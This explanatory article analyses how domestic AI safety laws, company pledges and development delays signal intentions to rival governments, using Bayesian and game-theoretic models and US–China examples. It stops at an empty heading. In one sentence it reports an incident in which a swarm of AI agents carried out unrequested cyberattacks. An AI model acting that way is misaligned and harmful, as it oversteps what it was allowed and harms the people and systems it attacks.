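# Domestic AI safety choices as signals to rival governments

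## Domestic AI safety choices and why rivals watch them

Domestic AI safety choices are the laws, orders, voluntary accords, testing requirements and development delays that a state or its companies adopt at home to reduce the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Most have a domestic purpose. A government may want to know whether a chatbot could help someone build a biological weapon before millions of its citizens can use it. But foreign governments also see these choices, and may infer from them what the state intends and whether it would keep an international agreement. In the study of signalling, the state that makes such a choice is the sender, and the rival government that interprets it is the receiver.

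An exchange from September 2026 shows how differently an AI developer and a rival government can see the same act. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called on developers to slow down. He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that safety work needed time to catch up. He presented this as restraint, and committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Two days later Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, responded by condemning "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). China's commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence of an American bid for "technological hegemony", according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown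 plan a Cold War script* (2026).

The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because Amodei's essay combined a call for slower AI development with pressure on China, and Chinese officials responded to the pressure. Amodei had asked Washington to keep advanced chips away from China and had written that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger", a line that ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quoted alongside Beijing's reply. Guo's published answer does not mention the slowdown, so it is poor evidence that Beijing objects to slower AI development as such.

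It was also unclear who was sending the signal. The day after the essay appeared, President Donald Trump played down the calls for a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". A Chinese official trying to judge American intentions that weekend had to choose between the views of a company chief and those of the president.

### Who makes the choice, and who can undo it

The maker of a choice matters to a receiver partly because it determines who can reverse it.

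| Who makes it | Example | What it takes to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | A statute that obliges developers to test models before release | A new vote, usually after public debate |
| Executive | A president's order that developers report their safety measures; an accord that the White House negotiates with companies | A new order, or a decision to stop honouring the accord |
| Military | A directive that keeps AI out of nuclear command and control | A new directive, which may stay secret |
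| Company | A pledge to admit outside evaluators; a delay in training a new model | A decision by the company's management |

A measure can move up this table. The use of outside evaluators began as Anthropic's own pledge. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that by November the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, had advocated similar steps for the whole industry. Amodei was by then proposing legislation to require them, the only one of the three approaches that would stop a company from backing out.

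Executive orders can be just as fragile as company pledges, even though they look more official. Before the US election of November 2024, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage warned in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that President Biden's order requiring safety information from developers might soon face a legal challenge, and that Trump had said he would reverse it. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after Biden had signed it, so a foreign government that had taken it for settled American policy would have been wrong.

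Delays are unusual in that a company cannot recover the weeks it gives up, but nothing obliges it to give up more.

How easily a government can reverse a safety choice also depends partly on whether outsiders would notice. One condition in Brundage's test for a reassuring developer is that outsiders would see signs early enough to act if its plans turned harmful. A statute meets this condition fairly well, since legislators normally have to debate and vote before they can repeal it. A military directive is weaker because the officials who issued it, even if sincere, may be able to rewrite it without anyone abroad noticing. The table also fits some countries better than others. Where one party controls both the legislature and the executive, a statute may be little harder to reverse than an order.

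Rival governments may not distinguish between a company's actions and those of its government. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States could reassure its rivals about powerful AI, gives the example of AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that surpassed human players at the board game Go. Chinese military researchers treated DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power, although DeepMind belonged to a private company. If this is common, companies can send signals that their government never chose to send, and can undermine ones that it did. A company's restraint might then also count in the state's favour, though the reaction to Amodei's essay suggests that rivals are at least as ready to attribute a company's hostility to the state.

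### Intentions, beliefs and control

When a rival adopts an AI safety rule, a government might learn what the rival intends towards it, how seriously the rival takes the risk, or whether the rival can make its own companies comply.

The receiver most wants to know the sender's intentions, but domestic rules often have little to do with them. In signalling theory, this hidden disposition is called the sender's type. A restrained sender keeps cooperating, while an exploitative one takes advantage of cooperation. Brundage distinguishes a domestic arena, in which governments protect their citizens from AI, from an international arena, in which they use AI for national security while trying to limit the fear this causes abroad. A requirement to test whether language models can help someone make biological weapons belongs mainly to the domestic arena. It may well benefit people in the rival country,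 because a catastrophe could cross borders, but a general there learns almost nothing from it about how the sender's armed forces will use the same models.

Rivals can more easily judge from a safety rule whether a government takes risk seriously. Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow down: the growing ability of AI to build its successors, and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. A Chinese reader could accept that he was sincerely worried about both. Such worry matters for diplomacy because it gives a state a selfish reason to keep an agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that the more an agreement lowers the chance of catastrophe, the more security a state gives up by abandoning it. Shared danger has led rivals to cooperate on strategic technology before.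 Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues cite an American and Chinese agreement to fight money laundering through cryptocurrency as a recent case in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reported that, before Trump's meeting with the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in September 2026, the China scholar Samm Sacks thought it would be enough for the two presidents to acknowledge that AI endangers both countries.

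However, a state can fear losing control of its AI and still want to use AI it can control to dominate a rival. Reducing the risk of losing control also helps it do so, because an AI system that reliably follows orders is a better weapon. In his essay, Amodei expressed both a real fear of misaligned AI and an explicit wish to preserve the American lead. A rival government could believe everything he wrote about the danger and be no more reassured about the lead.

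Control over companies matters because a government cannot guarantee a limit on AI development that its own developers are free to ignore. A law with inspections and penalties is good evidence of control once the government has enforced it against a large company, but a voluntary pledge is not. In his essay, Amodei asked governments to require other companies to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, and said that some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support. The essay was therefore evidence of what one company would do and of what the American government had not yet arranged.

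Even good evidence that a government controls its AI industry can worry a rival, because a government that can order a company to hold back a model may also be able to order it to hand the model to the army. A strict and well-enforced testing law could persuade a rival that the government takes the risk seriously and can govern its industry, without showing whether it plans to exploit its neighbours. Conversely, a state with no hostile plans may have weak AI laws because its legislature is deadlocked.

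### The security dilemma

Governments have reason to study each other's choices even when none of them wants a fight. In a security dilemma, one state's step to protect itself makes another less safe. The other state responds by protecting itself, and both can end up worse off. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) traces this competition to the lack of a central authority over states, which leaves each to look after its own strength whether or not it wants to dominate anyone.

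For example, the United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China to keep its lead in AI. Brundage notes that China is trying to detach itself from the global semiconductor supply chain as the restrictions cut it off. Each success weakens American leverage and gives Washington a reason to tighten the restrictions that still work. This cycle can continue even if neither country plans an attack. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that both countries want to ensure the other "cannot establish a tech chokepoint over them".

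The analyst Paul Scharre, whose argument appears in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), thinks many people are wrong to call the result an arms race and that "ordinary security dilemma" describes it better. He argues that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon that can be counted, and that military spending on it is growing far more slowly than spending does in a real arms race.

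The dilemma is worse because AI is hard to measure. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that AI cannot easily be counted like planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and frequently wrong. Rival governments may therefore disagree about who is ahead. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but the picture will not show what the models inside can do or whose instructions they follow. Laws, orders and announced delays are much easier to observe, which is probably one reason rivals pay attention to them.

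Misreading a rival's safety choices could have serious consequences. Rendall and colleagues fear that a race to build the most capable systems would push countries to cut corners on safety. Brundage points out that it is easier to be careful when you know that others are being careful too. Some politicians worry instead that a rival will treat restraint as an opportunity. Trump has argued against stronger regulation, saying it could let China overtake the United States.

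### Private information and the commitment problem

Suppose that a sender really is restrained. It may still fail to convince a receiver, for either of two reasons.

One difficulty in interpreting these choices is that the sender has private information, which the receiver cannot see. Suppose a country's leading developer postpones a new model by two months. Its testers may have found the model dangerous, or the training run may have failed. People inside the company know which, but a foreign ministry sees only the delay. If the ministry could read the company's internal messages, it would know the reason too.

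The commitment problem would remain. The receiver may know everything about the sender and still doubt its promise, because it can see that the sender will later have a reason to break it. Suppose cooperation is worth 10 to the sender and exploiting its rival today is worth 6. The sender prefers to cooperate and says so truthfully. If a technical breakthrough then raises the value of exploitation to 30, the sender would rather exploit, though its goals haven't changed. A receiver that knows all three numbers and expects the breakthrough has no reason to rely on the promise, even if the sender made it honestly.

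Patell and Guest apply this reasoning to a future in which AI gives the United States a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way against every rival and to keep that position indefinitely. They think such an advantage may not be possible, but rivals may fear it anyway and, in the extreme case, might attack to prevent it. If rivals were afraid only because they lacked information about American motives, better information would end the fear. If they were afraid of what the United States would be tempted to do once it had the advantage, American leaders would have to change their future options, for example by ensuring that breaking a promise would hurt them or that exploiting rivals would be technically impossible.

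The two remedies overlap in practice, since a public promise may both reveal something about a leader's aims and put the leader's reputation at stake. Still, it helps to ask which problem a domestic choice addresses. Publishing the results of safety tests reduces private information. A law that barred the armed forces from certain uses of AI, and that a later government would struggle to repeal, would address the commitment problem. Even a strict rule about bias in hiring software does little to solve either problem.

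### Two questions and the evidence for them

Rival governments may see a country's restraint at home as sincere without finding its later international promises more believable. Officials in Beijing, for example, might decide that an American president's safety order was sincere but still discount a treaty promise because the next president could reverse course.

Formal models can show when a rational receiver should change its mind, given assumptions about what each side wants. The standard models also assume that a sender's type stays fixed, but Patell and Guest point out that governments change their personnel and their aims. In experiments, researchers can vary one feature of a signal at a time and measure how people respond, though the participants are rarely leaders with a country's survival at stake. Arms-control history provides decisions by real governments and, decades later, some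 of the records behind them, but it mostly concerns weapons that are easier to count than AI. The US–China record covers the relevant technology and governments, but it is short, and much of it consists of public statements such as Guo's, which may differ from what officials conclude in private.

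## When a domestic rule tells a rival something about intentions

A safety law is evidence of good intentions only if a government with bad intentions would have been less likely to pass it. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much the law should change a rival's belief about those intentions.

Suppose a rival government starts with a 0.3 belief that the sender is restrained and a 0.7 belief that it is exploitative. The rival thinks a restrained state would pass a binding AI law with probability 0.6, and an exploitative one with probability 0.2. The sender then passes the law. Out of 100 such states, 30 would be restrained, and 18 of those would pass the law. The other 70 would be exploitative, and 14 of those would pass it. Restrained states account for 18 of the 32 laws, so the rival's belief should rise to 0.56:

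(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.18 / 0.32 = 0.56

Suppose the rival thinks an exploitative state would pass the law with probability 0.5. Then 35 of the 70 exploitative states would pass it, restrained states would account for only 18 of the 53 laws, and the rival's belief that the state is restrained would rise only to 0.34. The result differs only because the rival has thought of more reasons why an exploitative government might want such a law.

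A domestic AI safety law, however strict, reveals little about a government's intentions if peaceful and aggressive governments would both pass it for domestic reasons. Both usually have plenty of such reasons, since even a government that plans to bully its neighbours wants to keep its own citizens safe.

If passing the law raises a rival's belief that a state is restrained, not passing it must lower that belief. In the first example, 68 of the 100 states would pass no law and 12 of those would be restrained, so inaction should lower the rival's belief from 0.3 to 0.18. The drop is fairly small because many restrained states would also fail to pass a law.

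These probabilities are invented, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure the real ones for AI laws. *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation*, by Goldfien, Joseph and McManus, argues that leaders' choices at home can affect their reputations abroad, perhaps as much as their past foreign policy does. But its theory covers only certain domestic choices and what they reveal about how a leader is likely to behave in a crisis. Two analysts in the same ministry could reasonably reach 0.56 and 0.34 from the same AI law, even if neither is biased in how they read a rival.

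### What the law has to cost

A law reveals the sender's type completely only if restrained states pass it and exploitative ones do not, an outcome game theorists call separation. The benefits of passing the law must therefore outweigh its burdens for restrained states but not for exploitative ones.

Suppose the rival's trust is worth 5 to a restrained state, because it leads to lasting cooperation, and 2 to an exploitative state, which can cheat only once before the rival responds. If passing a law made either state lose 3, only the restrained state would gain by passing it, so the law would separate the two. But an exploitative state may have more to gain from trust than a restrained one. Trust might be worth 8 to it if it could use the rival's restraint to build a commanding lead in AI. A law that hurt both states equally would then fail to separate them, because any loss large enough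 to deter the exploitative state would also deter the restrained one. The law has to hurt the exploitative state more. A ban on certain offensive uses of AI might do this if a state that never wanted them lost 1 and a state that was counting on them lost 10.

Patell and Guest think that powerful AI could easily produce the harder of these cases. The gains from a decisive advantage might be so large that an aggressive state would make almost any sacrifice to look harmless, then wait until it was strong enough to attack. They conclude that it will be hard to tell aggressive states from peaceful ones by sacrifices that only convey information. Sacrifices that change what the sender would later want to do are more promising, but they are technically difficult to arrange and may have to be larger than politicians will accept.

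Kydd (2000) states in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of mutual cooperation. A state that values cooperation highly will accept some risk of exploitation to get it. If an untrustworthy state would accept the same risk, a rival learns nothing about a state's trustworthiness from seeing it do so.

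A rival should therefore ask what an exploitative government would lose by making a given AI safety choice. Such a government would lose almost nothing by requiring companies to test a model before they release it to the public, because its army could use the model during the tests. It would have more reason to avoid a limit on how large a model anyone in the country may train. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) points out that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI products, make it cheaper to turn civilian technology to military use. Hickey worries that this makes it harder to work out why another state is building them, but it also means that a limit on civilian training would hold back the army.

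A receiver learns less from a safety rule if it rewards governments for passing it. Suppose Beijing offered valuable trade concessions to any American government that passed a testing law. An exploitative administration might then pass one just to get the concessions, and the probability of its doing so could rise from 0.2, as in the first example, to 0.5. Beijing would get the law it wanted but learn little about the government that passed it. *Trust Cooperation and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity* sets out a formal model of this problem. The more reliably a receiver rewards cooperation, the more often hostile senders cooperate, and the less their cooperation reveals.

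### Four kinds of costly signal

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for a leader to make a signal costly. A leader can sink costs by paying for something up front, such as moving troops to a border, or tie hands by creating a penalty for backing down later, typically by making a threat or commitment in public so that voters will punish a retreat.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's sunk costs and tied-hands costs differ in when the sender incurs them and whether they depend on its later actions. The sender incurs sunk costs now and cannot recover them. It incurs tied-hands costs later, and only if it breaks its word. That leaves two combinations that Fearon did not name. Installment costs fall due in the future whatever the sender does. The sender incurs reducible costs now but can recover them by following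 through. Quek's example of installment costs is an American nuclear base in an allied country. Construction is a sunk cost, but the United States must also guard and staff the base for years.

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023) applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | What later conduct changes | CSET's AI examples |
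|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Now | Nothing | Licensing and registration rules; large investments in testing facilities |
| Tied hands | Later | The sender pays only if it breaks its word | Policy statements; votes in international bodies; public commitments to test models |
| Installment costs | Later | Nothing, provided the payments continue | Sustained verification; tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centres |
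| Reducible costs | Now | The sender recovers some or all of the cost by following through | Research into more interpretable models; work on AI investment standards; alternative designs for AI systems |

Quek also tested whether people respond to the four mechanisms differently. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults read about a Country X that had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from disputed land. Each participant learned that X's threat carried one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". They then rated, from 0 to 6, how likely X was to carry out the threat.

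| Kind of cost | Rating at cost 0 | Rating at cost 2 | Rating at cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A small cost made the threat more believable only when X could recover it. For the other three mechanisms, the ratings at costs 0 and 2 were statistically indistinguishable. Quek thinks a half-hearted signal may suggest that the sender was unwilling to pay for a bigger one. Installment costs did worst, as even a cost of 10 produced no clear improvement over a free threat, perhaps because people discount future payments.

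This would be discouraging for modest AI safety measures, many of which impose small costs spread over years. But Quek's participants were judging threats, and a promise of restraint may work differently. They also knew exactly what the signal cost, whereas a foreign ministry would have to guess how much a licensing rule had slowed a company whose work it could not observe.

### Do the AI examples fit?

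CSET defines a costly signal as one for which the sender will lose something if it backs down. This definition describes only tied hands, because a state that has sunk a cost has already incurred it, whether or not it backs down. This loose definition may explain why several of the examples fit their categories poorly.

Public commitments to test models bind a government only if somebody would punish it for stopping. Quek cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg's study of a dozen great-power crises, which found little evidence that such punishment played a crucial role in any of them. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States seemed to gain by it. Voters might well punish a government that stopped testing chatbots, but they would do so because they use chatbots themselves and had been put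 at risk. The threat of that punishment could keep a government testing, but it wouldn't stop the government from exploiting its rival.

Licensing is a poor example of a sunk cost. Setting up a licensing office costs money, but most of the burden is compliance, which companies bear every year and which the government can end by repealing the rule. In Quek's terms this is an installment cost, and a weaker kind because the sender can stop paying. Quek argues that such costs may need a tied-hands mechanism to support them, such as a political penalty for repeal.

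Testing facilities fit better because, like the nuclear base, they combine a sunk cost of construction with installment costs for staff and equipment. Announcing plans to build one incurs no sunk cost, however. An exploitative government would also want the facility, because a laboratory that can measure whether a model can break into computer networks is useful to anyone who plans to do so.

Verification and chip accounting impose installment costs, which a government keeps paying over time. The government could switch off monitoring software, so a rival should discount the future payments, but by less if the monitoring is built into hardware that would be more expensive to remove than to keep. Cost may matter less than what these tools reveal. If they let outsiders see what a country's AI chips are doing, a state with a secret weapons programme has far more to fear from them than a state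 without one. Adopting them could therefore help a rival tell the two kinds of state apart even if the tools were cheap.

Classifying research into interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, as a reducible cost is the least convincing of the assignments. A sender recovers a reducible cost by following through on its commitment, but a state that invests in interpretability gets its money back through more reliable models whether or not it exploits its rival. A better example would be a deposit that two governments each placed with a third country and recovered only after a year of successful inspections, so that neither could get its money back by cheating.

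Reducible costs raise a further difficulty, because some safety measures make aggression less dangerous for the state that adopts them. One of Quek's examples is civil defence. A state that builds bomb shelters may fight no better, but it will lose fewer people in a war, so its threat to fight becomes more believable. The American air force chief Carl Spaatz thought that Soviet shelter-building could be one of the most significant indicators of Soviet intentions. Protection against AI-enabled cyberattacks might send a similar signal. A country that has secured its own power grid has less to fear from retaliation if it attacks another country's, so a rival could reasonably see what officials at home would call a safety programme as preparation for a conflict.

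Most real measures combine several kinds of cost, which does not always make them more believable. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, modelled mobilisation as both sinking costs and tying hands, since the state pays for the troops and also becomes more likely to win. In this model, unlike those with only one mechanism, a state may rationally bluff. A rival that finds two kinds of cost in an AI law still has to ask whether an exploitative government would have accepted them.

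Company measures add another complication because companies often have other audiences in mind. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) treats companies, workers, governments and universities as parts of one system, in which calls for transparency spread as signals and influence behaviour. A company may give evaluators access to satisfy its customers or its own staff. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that some signals are unintentional and that companies may think about costs differently from governments. It also suggests that public and private actions can be a powerful signal when combined. Beijing would learn more about American intentions from one company's delay if Washington required the same delay of every company.

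Personal political risk may be more persuasive than money. *Getting Your Message Across*, a dissertation on how policymakers judge an adversary's reassurances, argues that they look for leaders who have risked their own position, which requires giving up some control over politics at home. By this standard, a president who fought a reluctant legislature for a limit on military AI, and might lose office over it, would be more reassuring than one who signed a popular testing order.

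### When the receiver should restrain itself

A law can change a rival's beliefs without changing its policy. The rival still has to decide whether to hold back its own AI programme, and it will suffer if it has misjudged the government that passed the law.

Kydd's work on trust concerns this sort of decision, which some simple algebra can illustrate. Let R be the receiver's payoff if both states restrain themselves, and P its payoff if both race. If the receiver races while the other restrains itself, it gets T. If it restrains itself while the other races, it gets S. Suppose that restrained senders hold back, exploitative ones race, and the receiver believes with probability p that the sender is restrained. It can then expect pR + (1 − p)S from restraint and pT + (1 − p)P from racing. The two are equal at

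p* = (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T))

and restraint pays whenever p is above p*. Here P − S is what the receiver loses by trusting an exploitative state, and R − T is what it loses by racing against a restrained one.

If R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, the threshold is 2/3, or about 0.67. The law in the first example raised the receiver's belief that the sender is restrained to only 0.56. At that belief, restraint has an expected value of 2.25 and racing 2.56, so the receiver should keep racing even though it now thinks the sender is probably restrained. A foreign observer who saw no change in the receiver's policy might wrongly conclude that the law had not changed the receiver's beliefs.

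A second, independent law with the same probabilities would raise the receiver's belief to 0.79. Restraint would then be worth 3.18 and racing 2.79, so the receiver should choose restraint.

Independence matters because the same legislative majority often passes several laws for the same reasons. Suppose a state that has passed one AI law will pass another with probability 0.9 if it is restrained and 0.7 if it is exploitative. The second law would raise the receiver's belief only from 0.56 to 0.62, still short of the threshold. Better evidence might come from a different part of the state, such as a court that enforced the first law against a military contractor.

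The threshold also depends on how bad it would be to fall behind. If S were −4 instead of 0, the threshold would rise to 0.86. Two independent laws would no longer be enough, but a third would raise the belief to 0.92. A government that expects to lose its independence if it loses the AI race will need far more evidence than one that expects to lose some export markets.

Scholars disagree about whether deeply distrustful states can ever get past this threshold. Offensive realists, as Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe them, hold that states must assume the worst about each other. Others hold that benign states should always be able to find a signal that sacrifices enough to be credible but not so much that it is too risky to send. A restrained government can pass a domestic AI safety law without much fear of exploitation, because a state that makes its own AI safer gets most of the benefit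 even if its rival does nothing in return. But an exploitative government gets the same benefit and would pass the law too, so the law would not help a rival tell the two apart.

All of this assumes that the receiver prefers mutual restraint to racing alone. If T is greater than R, no amount of trust will make it hold back. If T is 5 and the other payoffs are unchanged, a receiver that is certain of the sender's restraint gets 5 from racing and 4 from holding back. One that is certain the sender will race gets 2 from racing and 0 from holding back. Racing is also better at every belief in between, and the formula gives a threshold of 2, which is higher than any probability can be. A better signal from the sender would only make the receiver more confident that it could race alone.

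This can change if the two states face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each responds to any racing by racing in every later round. With T at 5, a receiver that trusts its rival does better to hold back as long as it values the next round at least one third as much as the present one. But if one state could win an AI race so completely that its rival could never punish it, there would be no next round that mattered, and the single-round result would apply.

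### How much is there to win?

Whether T is greater than R for AI depends largely on the value of winning and on the chance that a race ends in a catastrophe that also destroys the winner.

In a simple model of a race, a catastrophe is worth 0 and mutual restraint, which is assumed to avoid catastrophe altogether, is worth R. A state that races alone causes a catastrophe with probability q and otherwise wins a prize worth V, so its expected payoff is T = (1 − q)V. Mutual restraint is better for that state than racing alone when q is greater than 1 − R/V.

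| Value of winning, compared with mutual restraint | Risk of catastrophe above which restraint is better |
|---|---|
| 1.25 times as much | 20% |
| 2 times as much | 50% |
| 5 times as much | 80% |
| 20 times as much | 95% |

A government that expects only a modest commercial lead from racing should hold back even when the risk of disaster is fairly low, provided it trusts its rival to do the same. One that expects to dominate the world permanently might race even if it thought disaster was more likely than not.

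The belief needed for restraint also depends on how dangerous a two-sided race is. Suppose that R is 4, winning is worth 5, losing is worth 2, and a lone racer runs a 30% risk of catastrophe. If both states race, each has an even chance of winning. The belief needed is 0.41 when a two-sided race carries a 50% risk, so the single law from the first example is enough. At a 30% risk it rises to 0.68, and the single law is no longer enough. A more dangerous two-sided race lowers the belief needed because the receiver loses less by holding back if its rival races.

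Nobody knows which row of the table describes AI. Patell and Guest report that some people expect a decisive advantage, partly because a small lead in AI could grow into a much larger one. That would put the prize near the bottom of the table. They also note that the leading state would have to reduce the damage from retaliation, including nuclear retaliation, to an acceptable level, which would be very hard. If it could not, the prize would be much smaller. Governments will act on how large they believe the prize is, and rivals may believe different things.

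This suggests that a domestic law can also reveal how dangerous a government thinks racing is. Take two equally selfish governments that both value winning twice as much as mutual restraint. One thinks that racing alone carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and the other thinks the risk is 60%. The first should race and the second should hold back, even though neither cares about the other, so in this model fear of catastrophe can be enough to restrain a state.

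A rival could learn something useful from a law that only a frightened government would pass. One possible example is a requirement that companies wait before using a new model to develop the next one. It would do little for consumers and would slow the country's progress, so a government that saw no danger in fast progress would have little reason to adopt it. The rival would also need to know that the government feared the technology itself, because a government that mainly feared losing might go on racing.

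### Does regulation hand over the lead?

Trump is one of many who warn that domestic regulation could make the United States lose its lead. In 2025, Senator Ted Cruz opposed "European-style regulations" in order to beat China, and Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". OpenAI told the government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. Even Amodei, who called for a slowdown in 2026, told Congress in 2023 that an American pause would give power to adversaries. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects these statements and calls the policy behind them the "Regulation Sacrifice".

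The argument can be made stronger than these slogans suggest. Suppose AI is starting to speed up its own development, so that a delay of a few months grows into a gap of years. A country that holds back is certain to lose ground immediately, while any reassurance it gains depends on how a suspicious government interprets its restraint. If it puts the probability that its rival is restrained at 0.3, the payoffs used earlier give 1.2 for holding back and 2.3 for racing. Choosing a painless rule wouldn't help, since an exploitative state would adopt one too. To convince the rival, the country has to give up something that an exploitative state would badly want, which in AI probably means some of its lead. If the rival then turns out to be exploitative, the most persuasive signal will also have done the most damage, so it might be better to win first and write the rules afterwards.

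Abiri replies that this reasoning rests on three premises, and disputes them all: that a lead will last, that regulation seriously slows innovation, and that getting ahead without safeguards makes a country safer.

Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, according to the 2025 edition of Stanford University's AI Index. If rivals catch up that quickly, V is not much greater than R and there is little reason to race for it. This is a serious objection to expecting a permanent advantage from a few months of deregulation. But a gap in test scores during one period cannot show whether a lead would last once AI was doing much of the research. A narrow gap also means that a short delay could drop a country out of first place, even if only for a while.

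Abiri argues that good regulation often helps innovation, because clear rules reduce uncertainty and investors prefer them to unpredictable liability. Much of the research on this question concerns environmental rules. Abiri cites a review that found their effects on competitiveness were generally small, and credits environmental standards with creating the electric car makers Tesla and BYD. This is reasonable support for rules about testing, disclosure and liability, but much weaker support for a limit on training. Such a limit works by slowing companies down, whereas an emissions standard still lets a manufacturer build as many cars as it likes.

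Abiri's last argument is that deregulation makes the deregulating country less safe. In the near term, it leaves the country open to cyberattacks and AI-generated disinformation. Later, it could give small groups the means to make biological weapons, and eventually lead to the release of systems that nobody can control. In the race model's terms, Abiri thinks q is high and grows as both sides remove their safeguards. Abiri finds similar reasoning in Beijing, so each country's deregulation can become the other's excuse. Repealing laws makes this worse, because a rival that treats passing a law as evidence of restraint should treat its repeal as evidence against restraint.

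This last argument seems the strongest of the three, because a country gains nothing from reaching a disaster first, even if its lead is durable and regulation is expensive. The argument is less persuasive to a government that believes it can control the risks better than its rivals can. Such a government might even conclude that it has a duty to win.

Abiri's reply defends regulation better than it defends the use of regulation as a signal. If well-designed rules impose little burden and help a country's companies, a government should adopt them whatever its rival does. An exploitative government should adopt them for the same reasons, so a rival will learn little about intentions from them. Limits on training or on military use could be more informative, but the fear of losing the lead is harder to dismiss for those. A government that wants to reassure its rival with such a limit needs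 a way to keep its losses bearable if the rival does not respond. It could set an expiry date and renew the limit only if the rival adopted one of its own, although the sooner the limit expires, the less an exploitative state would lose by copying it.

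## Whether domestic law makes an international promise more believable

A government that makes a promise to a rival may lose power before it has to keep the promise, or may later have stronger reasons to cheat. The rival therefore has to judge how hard it would be to undo the domestic choices behind the promise. Domestic law can make reversal slow and public, but the institutions behind that law can also stop a government from making or keeping a promise.

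### How a law ties a later government

Suppose a country limits by law how quickly developers may scale up their models, then promises a rival that it will keep the limit. An agency hires inspectors to enforce it. Developers build compliance teams and file regular reports, auditors earn a living checking those reports, and courts settle disputes in published rulings. If a new government wants to drop the limit five years later, it has to win a vote. The agency and the auditors will probably oppose the change, and so may developers who have already paid to comply and do not want a less careful competitor. The fight could take months, which would give the rival time to prepare.

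Peter Cowhey made a general version of this argument in *Domestic Institutions and the Credibility of International Commitments* (1993), which compared the United States with Japan. He argued that other countries can rely more on a great power's commitments if its division of powers makes policy hard to reverse and if outsiders can see how it makes decisions. Lisa Martin, in *Democratic Commitments* (2000), argued that governments make more credible commitments when they involve their legislatures from the start. A parliament's objections do less damage before its government signs an agreement than after. Martin found that European Union member states whose parliaments supervised European policy closely, such as Denmark, were better at putting agreed rules into national law.

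Brett Ashley Leeds argued in *Domestic Political Institutions, Credible Commitments, and International Cooperation* (1999) that democratic leaders can commit more credibly because they answer to voters and cannot change policy quickly. Her data on pairs of states from 1953 to 1978 supported this when both states were democracies. But a democracy and an autocracy, like the United States and China, cooperated less readily than two autocracies did. One reason may be that a democracy that cannot change course quickly is also slow to respond when its partner cheats.

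Most of this research concerns states that expected to keep dealing with each other on many subjects. It supports the idea that legislatures can strengthen a promise, but it is weaker evidence about two rivals that each suspect the other of seeking a permanent lead.

### Ratification and elections

Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) describes a leader as playing two games at once, one with foreign negotiators and one with the domestic groups that must approve the result. Suppose American and Chinese negotiators could both accept a limit on training anywhere between 50 and 100 units of computing power, but the US Senate would reject any limit below 90. Only a limit between 90 and 100 would then be acceptable to everyone. If the negotiators settle on 80, the Senate will reject the treaty and the United States will break its word even though its president was sincere. Putnam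 called this involuntary defection. He also noted that a leader can use a stubborn legislature as a bargaining tool, so a rival has reason to be suspicious when negotiators say their legislature prevents them from conceding more.

Treaties are unusually hard to approve in the United States, because two thirds of the senators present must vote for them. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate agreement that bound rich countries without setting commitments for developing ones. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol the following year but never submitted it for approval.

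Elections create a further risk, because new leaders may not want what their predecessors wanted. Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch argued in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (2004) that this turnover makes democracies more likely to abandon an ally in wartime. A year earlier, Leeds had found that non-democracies broke their wartime alliance promises more often, so the statistical evidence does not settle whether a rival should trust democracies less. Autocracies also change leaders, and a successor who depends on different supporters may meet less resistance to changing course.

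### The Iran nuclear deal

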